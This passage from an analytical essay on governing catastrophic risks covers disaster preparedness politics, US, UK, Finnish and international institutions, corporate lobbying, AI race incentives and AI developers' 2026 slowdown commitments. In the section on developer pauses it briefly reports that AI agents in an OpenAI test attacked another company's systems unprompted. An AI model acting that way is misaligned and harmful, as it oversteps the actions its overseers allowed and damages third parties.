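4. The protection lasts longer than that but loses value as defences wear out and money could earn interest elsewhere. Together these divide the benefit by about 1.47 for every four years that pass. Added up over all future cycles, it comes to about $15.

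The first step has a wide margin of error, so the single-cycle figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. Even the low end would justify the spending. But the estimate is an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project they fund is probably less urgent.

Voters rewarded only disaster relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops. Money for shared needs, such as clearing debris, earned no votes. Nearly all preparedness spending is for shared needs, which helps explain why voters don't reward it. Short-sightedness explains less, because spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years.

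Interest in preparation can rise after a disaster and then fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents ranked repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were worded slightly differently, which may explain some of the fall.

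A later study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), disputes the idea that voters care only about relief. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent said they would put prevention first and 20 per cent relief. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent in the news, again found that most people put prevention first.

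Gilens and colleagues also found 11 proposals on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved nine, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all proposals from state legislatures over a similar period. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but together with the surveys they make it hard to argue that voters oppose it.

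The two studies can both be right, because survey respondents were told what the governor had done, while real voters seldom hear about a levee that held. Politicians may also see little reason to publicise prevention, since earlier research cited by Gilens and colleagues found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

Voters may reward disaster preparation when it is publicised. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the Democrats, who held the presidency, in these communities than elsewhere. Other differences between the communities could explain that. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day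 of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

All this evidence concerns disasters that voters have seen before. A politician who lowers the chance of nuclear war has even less to show for it, because voters have no previous case for comparison.

### The American law of 2022

In December 2022 the United States Congress tried to give extreme risks an owner by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. As the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets them out, most of the duties fall on the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of FEMA:

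- The two must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with senior officials from across the government, including the National Security Adviser and the departments of defence, energy and health.
- The Secretary must report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years, on the chance of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years.
- The Secretary must add to federal emergency plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, even if much of the country's infrastructure fails for a long time.

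A further section, reproduced on the customs law website CustomsMobile, requires FEMA to test the strategy in a national exercise within a year after it is added to the plans.

The Act creates duties to study catastrophes and look after survivors, but it does not make anyone responsible for lowering the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The Secretary can consult other departments but gets no power to direct them, and the Act provides no money for the work. An earlier version of the bill would have required the President to set up a committee of senior officials on global catastrophic risk within 90 days, but that section is struck out in the text the U.S. Congress published.

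The deadlines are also weak. The clause that orders the strategy sets no date for it. The exercise is due within a year after the strategy is added to the plans, so it is not required if the strategy never appears.

The first report was due in December 2023. The department and FEMA commissioned the underlying assessment from the research organisation RAND, which announced its publication on 31 October 2024, ten months after that deadline. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined how good the evidence was for each danger. Geological records support fairly precise estimates for asteroids and volcanoes. An impact large enough to cause global devastation happens about once in ten million years, and the largest kind of eruption about once in 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more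 than 80 per cent. There was little evidence about AI from either observation or rigorous models.

The law requires experts to estimate the total risk over 30 years, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. Because estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary so widely, a single total would have suggested more knowledge than anyone has. But the choice leaves officials without a simple way to compare spending an extra dollar on one danger with spending it on another.

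Willis and colleagues' recommendations include more research, more international cooperation and regular risk assessments. They address these to "the United States and other countries", which leaves open who should carry them out. They also advise governments to write plans for a danger once the evidence about it is adequate. On its own, this advice would delay plans for AI and deliberately released pathogens the longest, because the evidence on those is among the weakest. They reduce that problem by also advising governments to adapt their planning to uncertainty that research cannot remove.

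### American offices since 2025

The government does not appear to have published the strategy that the Act requires. In March 2025 President Trump instead ordered a new National Resilience Strategy and a national risk register. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the register was due within 240 days, by mid-November. National Security Adviser Michael Waltz, budget director Russell Vought and other agency heads were responsible for the register. They had real power, but Waltz lost his post about six weeks after the order. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a critic of the order, expects it to leave the federal government much less active in disaster preparedness and recovery.

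FEMA, which must lead the exercise, has lost roughly a third of its full-time staff through layoffs, retirements and resignations. It had three acting heads during 2025. Even before the staff losses, it had little spare capacity. In November 2024, after two hurricanes had struck within a fortnight that autumn, only 4 per cent of its main disaster field workforce was free to deploy, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

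FEMA also gets emergencies that don't clearly belong to any other agency. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* cites 11 deployments in 2022 and 2023 for incidents outside the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. An agency that can take on unforeseen work is useful in a catastrophe, but each such job takes people away from preparing for one.

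Changing FEMA's place in government has proved slow. FEMA was an independent cabinet agency before it joined the new Department of Homeland Security after the September 2001 attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*. In September 2025 a House committee approved a bill that would restore its cabinet rank. The full House had not acted on the bill by February 2026, according to NEMA's *Legislative Update* (2026), a bulletin for state emergency managers. The Congressional Research Service later found no matching bill in the Senate. In May 2026 a council that Trump had appointed to review FEMA issued its own plan and proposed phasing it in over two to three years.

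Pandemic offices have opened and closed even faster. The White House set up a directorate for global health security in 2016, merged it into others in 2018 and restored it in 2021. In December 2022 Congress wrote a separate pandemic preparedness office into law, so a president could not simply abolish it. But Congress cannot easily force a president to fill an office, and the administration that took office in January 2025 left this one practically without staff. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* also records cuts to staff and funding at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency that tracks outbreaks.

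### Britain's risk register and Finland's stores

The British government assesses the main dangers to the country in secret and gives each one a lead department. Since 2008 it has also published a shorter version of the assessment, the National Risk Register. The 2025 edition puts the chance of a pandemic at between 5 and 25 per cent over five years and describes a plausible worst case with up to 840,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. Anyone can therefore see what the government expects and ask the responsible minister about it.

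In December 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised these arrangements in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It thought that the government kept too much secret and that its two-year outlook was too short for rare dangers. It called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer.

The government made some of these changes. It now assesses the risk of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, though still only two for attacks, and it published much more of the secret assessment in its 2023 register. It also appointed a head of resilience, set up a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and promised Parliament a yearly statement. It did not appoint a chief risk officer with the powers the committee wanted. Covid had already put pressure on ministers to reform, so the committee deserves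 only part of the credit.

Covid had also shown that a country can be badly prepared for a risk even when one department is responsible for it. The health department was in charge of pandemic planning before 2020. A public inquiry under Heather Hallett concluded in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. A large pandemic exercise in 2016 had produced 22 lessons, and by June 2020 departments had fully dealt with only eight. The inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead on emergencies that affect the whole of society, since a health department does not control schools, borders or the economy. It also recommended an independent body to check the government's preparations.

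Finland has gone further by giving one agency its own funding. Its National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, has a legal duty to keep essential goods and services available in a crisis. It holds several months' worth of grain and fuel, along with medical supplies, and works with hundreds of companies to plan how to keep production going. A levy on energy pays for this through a fund outside the ordinary state budget, so the agency does not compete with schools and hospitals for money every year.

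In spring 2020 the agency could release protective equipment from its stockpiles. It also bought masks from China that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and its director lost his job within days. The failure was embarrassing, but it was clear who was responsible. The arrangement might be hard to copy, because Finland's long border with Russia and memory of wartime shortages may make its voters unusually willing to pay for stockpiles. The agency also deals only with the consequences of a pandemic or a nuclear war and does nothing to make either less likely.

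### International bodies

The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention is very small for the size of the risk it is responsible for. The Geneva office had three staff until treaty members added a fourth post for 2023. It organises meetings, puts governments in touch with one another and collects the yearly declarations that members have agreed to make about their laboratories, though only about half submit them. By comparison, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has around 500 staff and a budget of about 80 million euros, some 60 times that of the biological treaty.

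Money explains only part of the difference, because the biological treaty has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022, with claims about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. Members also failed in December 2024 to agree on two modest additions, one to review new science and one to help countries cooperate, because every decision needs consensus. Doubling the unit's budget would pay for better meetings but would not give anyone the authority to inspect laboratories.

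The World Health Organization (WHO) has thousands of staff, but it too depends on its members' consent. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which commits the countries that join it to better prevention and surveillance. Drug companies that take part would set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. The agreement states that the WHO cannot order a country to change its laws, ban travellers or impose a lockdown.

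The WHO's pandemic agreement needs an annex on how countries will share pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for the samples they send. Countries with large drug industries want fast access to samples on terms that will not drive companies away. The WHO's members set May 2026 as the target for completing the annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so the WHO has lost a large donor and a country with many of the companies whose products the agreement is meant to share.

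Since September 2025, the revised International Health Regulations have required countries that accept them to name a national authority responsible for carrying them out. The United States rejected the revision, and governments that accept it can still choose an office with little money or influence.

The UN Secretary-General asked for standing arrangements to bring governments, banks and companies together in a global emergency. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, the General Assembly asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing powers. Since then, the UN has created panels to study risks more readily than it has made anyone responsible for managing them. In December 2024 the Assembly set up a group of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, over the objections of France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and in 2025 it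 created a scientific panel on AI. These panels may settle disputed facts, but they cannot instruct governments.

The table compares what each of these bodies must do with the power and money it has.

| Body | Duty | Authority | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secretary of Homeland Security and head of FEMA, under the 2022 Act | Assess the risks, plan for survivors' needs and run an exercise | Can consult other departments but not direct them | None from the Act |
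| UK Cabinet Office | Assess risks and coordinate plans | Shares it with lead departments | Mostly in the departments' own budgets |
| Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency | Keep essential supplies available | Can buy and store goods and make contracts with companies | Its own fund, from an energy levy |
| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | Help members run the treaty | None over members | Part of a treaty budget of about $1.4 million a year |
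| WHO | Coordinate the response to outbreaks | Can declare an emergency and give advice | Members' dues and donations |
| UN Secretary-General, under the Pact for the Future | Consider how to improve the response to global shocks | Can bring governments together | No dedicated fund |

### Would one office for all extreme risks do better?

The Lords committee wanted one central office to oversee preparation for all these dangers. Critics of such offices can reply that the dangers have little in common before they happen. Preventing an accidental missile launch takes experts in warning systems and military command, while stopping an engineered virus takes virologists. An office with 40 staff covering 20 dangers could assign only two people to each, and they would have to persuade a ministry with hundreds of specialists. An expert agency, such as NASA for asteroids, already has the laboratories,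 contacts and budget.

A broad department may also neglect one danger when another dominates the news. In Healy and Malhotra's data, federal spending on preparedness other than firefighting fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. Meanwhile, total preparedness spending rose to $3.55 a person because of new firefighting grants, most of them related to terrorism. The merger cannot be the whole cause, since FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security only in 2003, but the figures show how quickly a government can shift its attention even while it spends more on preparedness overall.

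A small office near the head of government is easy to close or leave without staff, as happened to the White House pandemic offices. An agency that runs laboratories or pays grants in many districts has more people to defend it.

Leaving everything to expert agencies creates other problems. GAO counts more than 30 federal bodies involved in disaster recovery and has suggested that Congress consider an independent commission to recommend reforms. Britain's health department was an expert agency, but its expertise in influenza did not extend to running schools during a lockdown. Different dangers can also have some of the same consequences. A nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, but the defence ministries, geological surveys and space agencies that deal with these dangers are not responsible for storing grain.

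The better arrangement is probably to make expert agencies responsible for prevention and have a small central unit find what they have left out. Judging by Finland's agency, one body can be responsible for a shared consequence, such as a loss of food supplies, whatever the cause. The central unit would need few scientists, but it would need the power to decide which department pays, which the American Act does not give. In the example of clean air in public buildings, if a finance ministry charged each of the five departments $2 million, each would end up $4 million better off.

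## What holds back those who profit from a danger, or compete to create it?

A finance ministry can make five departments share the cost of clean air because none of them earns money from dirty air. Oil companies and AI developers earn money from the activity that creates the danger, and they can hold back efforts to reduce it in two ways. Some oppose limits that would cost them money, and may deny the danger in public. Others acknowledge the danger and say they would accept limits, but keep building because a rival would otherwise overtake them. A government has to outvote or compensate the companies that oppose limits, while those worried about being overtaken need to know that their rivals will stop too.

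### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies 2 billion dollars and spare 300 million citizens 6 billion dollars in expected losses. That is a cost of 400 million dollars for each company and a gain of 20 dollars for each citizen. If 20 million dollars of lobbying lowers the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, a company that pays for it saves 40 million dollars on average. A citizen who takes a day off work to speak at a hearing loses more in wages than the rule is worth to them.

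Olson's argument about small groups implies that five companies can organise far more easily than 300 million citizens. A rule may therefore fail even when it would do three times as much good as harm.

### Exxon's climate research and public denial

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at the oil company Exxon, told its top managers that if humans were changing the climate, most scientists believed the most likely cause was carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Exxon then did its own research and fitted a supertanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea.

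In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes checked Exxon's forecasts of global warming. The company's scientists had predicted average warming of about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections they reported from 1977 to 2003 proved accurate.

In public, the company expressed doubt about global warming. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than 20 years earlier. In an earlier study, published in 2017, Supran and Oreskes compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company ExxonMobil. They found that 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that humans were warming the climate. Only 12 per cent of the opinion-style advertisements in the *New York Times* did so, while 81 per cent expressed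 doubt.

ExxonMobil replied that it had published its research openly and that the study attributed Mobil's advertisements to Exxon, although the two were separate companies until 1999. Open publication is a fair answer to the charge that Exxon hid its science, but far more voters read newspapers than climate journals. Supran and Oreskes later argued that Exxon and the merged company had each promoted doubt too.

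Companies also promoted doubt together. The Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal and car companies supported from 1989 to 2002, opposed limits on emissions. In 1995 its scientific advisers wrote in a draft that the basic science of climate change could not be denied. The draft also rebutted climate sceptics' arguments, but the coalition cut the rebuttal from the final version.

More research would not have ended this opposition, because the companies already had accurate forecasts. It is harder to say how much their denial delayed climate policy, because politicians could oppose a treaty without doubting the science. In July 1997, for example, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries.

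The sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than 2 billion dollars spent on climate lobbying in Washington between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies spent about ten times as much as environmental groups and the renewable energy industry.

### AI money in the elections of November 2026

In 2026, part of the AI industry also funded supporters of AI regulation, so they were not outspent in this way. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending and results in the table, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports the aims and most of the donors listed.

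| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
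| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Stan cites a lower count, from a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. It is probably lower because the tracker leaves out state races and overheads. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of the money went to elections.

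The two sides were therefore close to equal, but this does not show that the public had organised itself. The public's side depended heavily on one AI company and people connected with it, and would be much weaker if they changed their minds. The super PAC totals also leave out a lot of money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election, mainly to Republicans. That is more than twice the $50 million they gave Leading the Future, although the two men have interests besides AI.

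The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, in which Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Sledge traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation. By spending heavily to defeat a few candidates, the industry can warn every other legislator without fighting every race.

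Bores lost, but the warning was weaker than it might have been, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. NDTV Profit reports that the attack mobilised supporters of regulation and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

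Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In South Carolina, two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

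Opponents of regulation still have an advantage, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A federal law needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 of the 100 senators, and usually the president's signature, so its opponents need to win at only one of these steps. If a bill had a 70 per cent chance of clearing each step, independently of the others, it would pass only about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate.

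States can pass laws without the Senate, so the two networks fight hardest over whether federal rules should override state ones. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Some critics think Anthropic supports regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders write the rules to keep competitors out. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

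Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies whose models are among the most advanced. But he leaves regulators to set the threshold, so smaller companies cannot yet know whether they would be exempt. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture for another reason. In UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, and that business loses power over an issue once the public starts to care about it. Anthropic could gain from rules that also benefit the public, so its motive does not show whether the rules are good for the public.

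### Why a worried company does not stop alone

The next table uses invented payoffs for two AI companies that both fear a catastrophe. Higher numbers are better, and company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race, since each would get 8 instead of 3. But A does better by racing whether B slows down (10 instead of 8) or races (3 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both race. If they only promise each other to slow down, each still gains by secretly breaking the promise.

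Verification can change this. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats, early enough for the other company to start racing too, so that both get 3. A company that cheats an honest partner then expects 6.5, the average of 10 and 3, which is less than the 8 it would get by keeping its word. If the chance of being caught is *q*, a company that cheats expects 10 − 7*q*, which is less than 8 when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

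A still needs B to keep the agreement, however good the inspectors are. If B cheats and the inspectors catch half of all cheats, A expects 1.5 if it stays honest but would get 3 by cheating too. With these numbers, A should keep the agreement only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, that threshold falls to about 7 per cent. Verification therefore turns the dilemma into an assurance problem, and good verification makes that problem easy to solve.

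The result depends on how much a company values winning. If A believed that the winner of a race would die along with everyone else, racing alone would be worth far less than 10, and A would slow down whenever it trusted B. Many developers instead think they would handle the technology more safely than a rival or a hostile government. That belief makes winning look better and losing look worse, so a company can race because it fears what would happen if someone else won.

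A promise to give up biological weapons can fail without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the United States was cheating too.

An agreement between two companies also does not bind any others. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stops for half a year could lose its whole lead to a competitor outside the agreement. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count such races among the conditions that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

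### What AI developers promised up to September 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own models that dates from 2023, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. The news outlet Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition therefore appears to have prompted the change, and the reasoning matches the top right cell of the table, where a company that slows down alone gets nothing. The old pledge was not strongly binding either, since Anthropic could rewrite it whenever it chose.

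In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Such an offer is safe to make and could solve an assurance problem, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others would too. But it has no effect while even one rival refuses. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's offer a pledge that the company would never have to keep.

In July, AI company staff called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter was not binding, but companies that compete for scarce researchers have reason to listen to their staff. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that other companies then became much more interested in those practices. OpenAI's staff had similar leverage over Brockman's donation.

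The first training pauses followed an incident in July, when AI agents in a test at OpenAI attacked another company's systems without being asked to. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found less severe incidents of its own, said on 31 August that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, so no outsider could hold it to the pause.

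On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace across the industry. He gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and the July incident suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
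2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps, the only one it could take without a partner. The evaluators resemble the officials regulators place inside banks, and they would do the job of the inspectors in the invented game.

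The four largest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. The developers had also privately discussed a joint safety body, according to *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026). But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, saw no need to slow down.

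Agreeing in public did not commit anyone to a particular speed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Competition law is another, because a joint slowdown could count as an illegal cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. A law that required every company to slow down would remove that obstacle.

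After weeks of public warnings, the White House produced a voluntary agreement on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it. The agreement makes it more likely that somebody will notice when a company takes unsafe risks, but it has no legal force, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

### The US–China dialogue and the calls for a law

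Meanwhile, in late September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the talks were meant to keep human judgement in control, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

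In November Trump and Xi Jinping met in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement also does not cover how fast either country develops AI, and Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". An unwritten understanding without inspections is weaker even than the Biological Weapons Convention. However, a warning channel can be useful to both sides even if neither trusts the other about the pace of development.

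On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment.

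The proposed law would solve both problems in the payoff table, at least within the United States. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that every leading company would have to accept embedded evaluators and mandatory tests, and regulators could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

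A few hours later Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove that it had reliable safeguards before going beyond the current limit. They did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts, objected in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that even a strict American law would not be enough, because making advanced AI safe would probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland argued that the United States should therefore pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers should resume, but only as fast as they had to.

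Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He and Lifland disagree about how long safety research will take. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a slowdown among companies that are six to twelve months ahead might provide a useful part of that time. On Lifland's view, their lead would run out long before the research was finished.

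### Did concern or circumstances make the companies act?

The hopeful reading is that years of concern finally produced action. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because rivals might overtake it, but in November it delayed a model without waiting for rivals to do the same. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, Anthropic slowed down while a major competitor did not, which a company should never do according to the payoff table.

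Anthropic also let outsiders examine its work. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That was an awkward finding for a company that says the industry should slow down. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

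Sceptics reply that companies acted only after incidents and within commercial limits. The timing supports the first claim. Amodei has worked on AI risks since about 2016, so concern alone cannot explain why the pauses came in August 2026. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. That may be true, but OpenAI's pauses still followed particular incidents, and Amodei gave the July incident as one of his two reasons for writing in September.

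It is hard to judge how much the delay set Anthropic back. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half its lead. But a company that is improving twice as fast as last year still makes about 77 per cent more progress than last year if it stops for six weeks. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

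Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the training starts. Anthropic had told investors about the delay in a filing on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes it did postpone something. Anthropic also released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

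Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. But an important share index was adding the company that evening, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay. Slower development may even help developers financially, because each new model costs more than the last.

Most of this evidence fits both readings. A company that cared only about safety might have started with a delay it could survive, and one that cared only about money might have chosen a delay that cost it little. The two companies would behave differently if safety became very expensive. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.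 One candidate admitted they would not be happy.

For now, Anthropic's directors and shareholders would have to make that choice with no law requiring their rivals to do the same. Ya Libnan reports that by early December the United States had passed no new AI law since Amodei's September essay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, a judgement that Anthropic alone will make.

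## When has knowledge of a danger led to organised action, and what was different?

No treaty limits how fast companies may develop AI, but in the 1980s a treaty set deadlines for every major maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments have also eradicated smallpox, dismantled much of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and set up a worldwide search for asteroids. People knew of each danger before anyone organised against it, in one case for more than a century.

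### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) traces the end of CFCs to consumer boycotts of spray cans in the 1970s, long before governments reached any agreement. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but CFC use kept growing in refrigerators, foams and solvents, which had no equally cheap alternative.

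The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a full phase-out.

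The treaty dealt with distrust, free-riding and unequal costs separately:

- It took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so nobody had to make the cuts alone.
- Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them.
- Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund paid the extra cost of converting their factories.

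The trade rules became more effective as membership grew. Suppose a country saves 100 million dollars by staying out but would lose 200 million in trade if every other country were a member. Joining becomes the better choice once members account for more than half of that trade.

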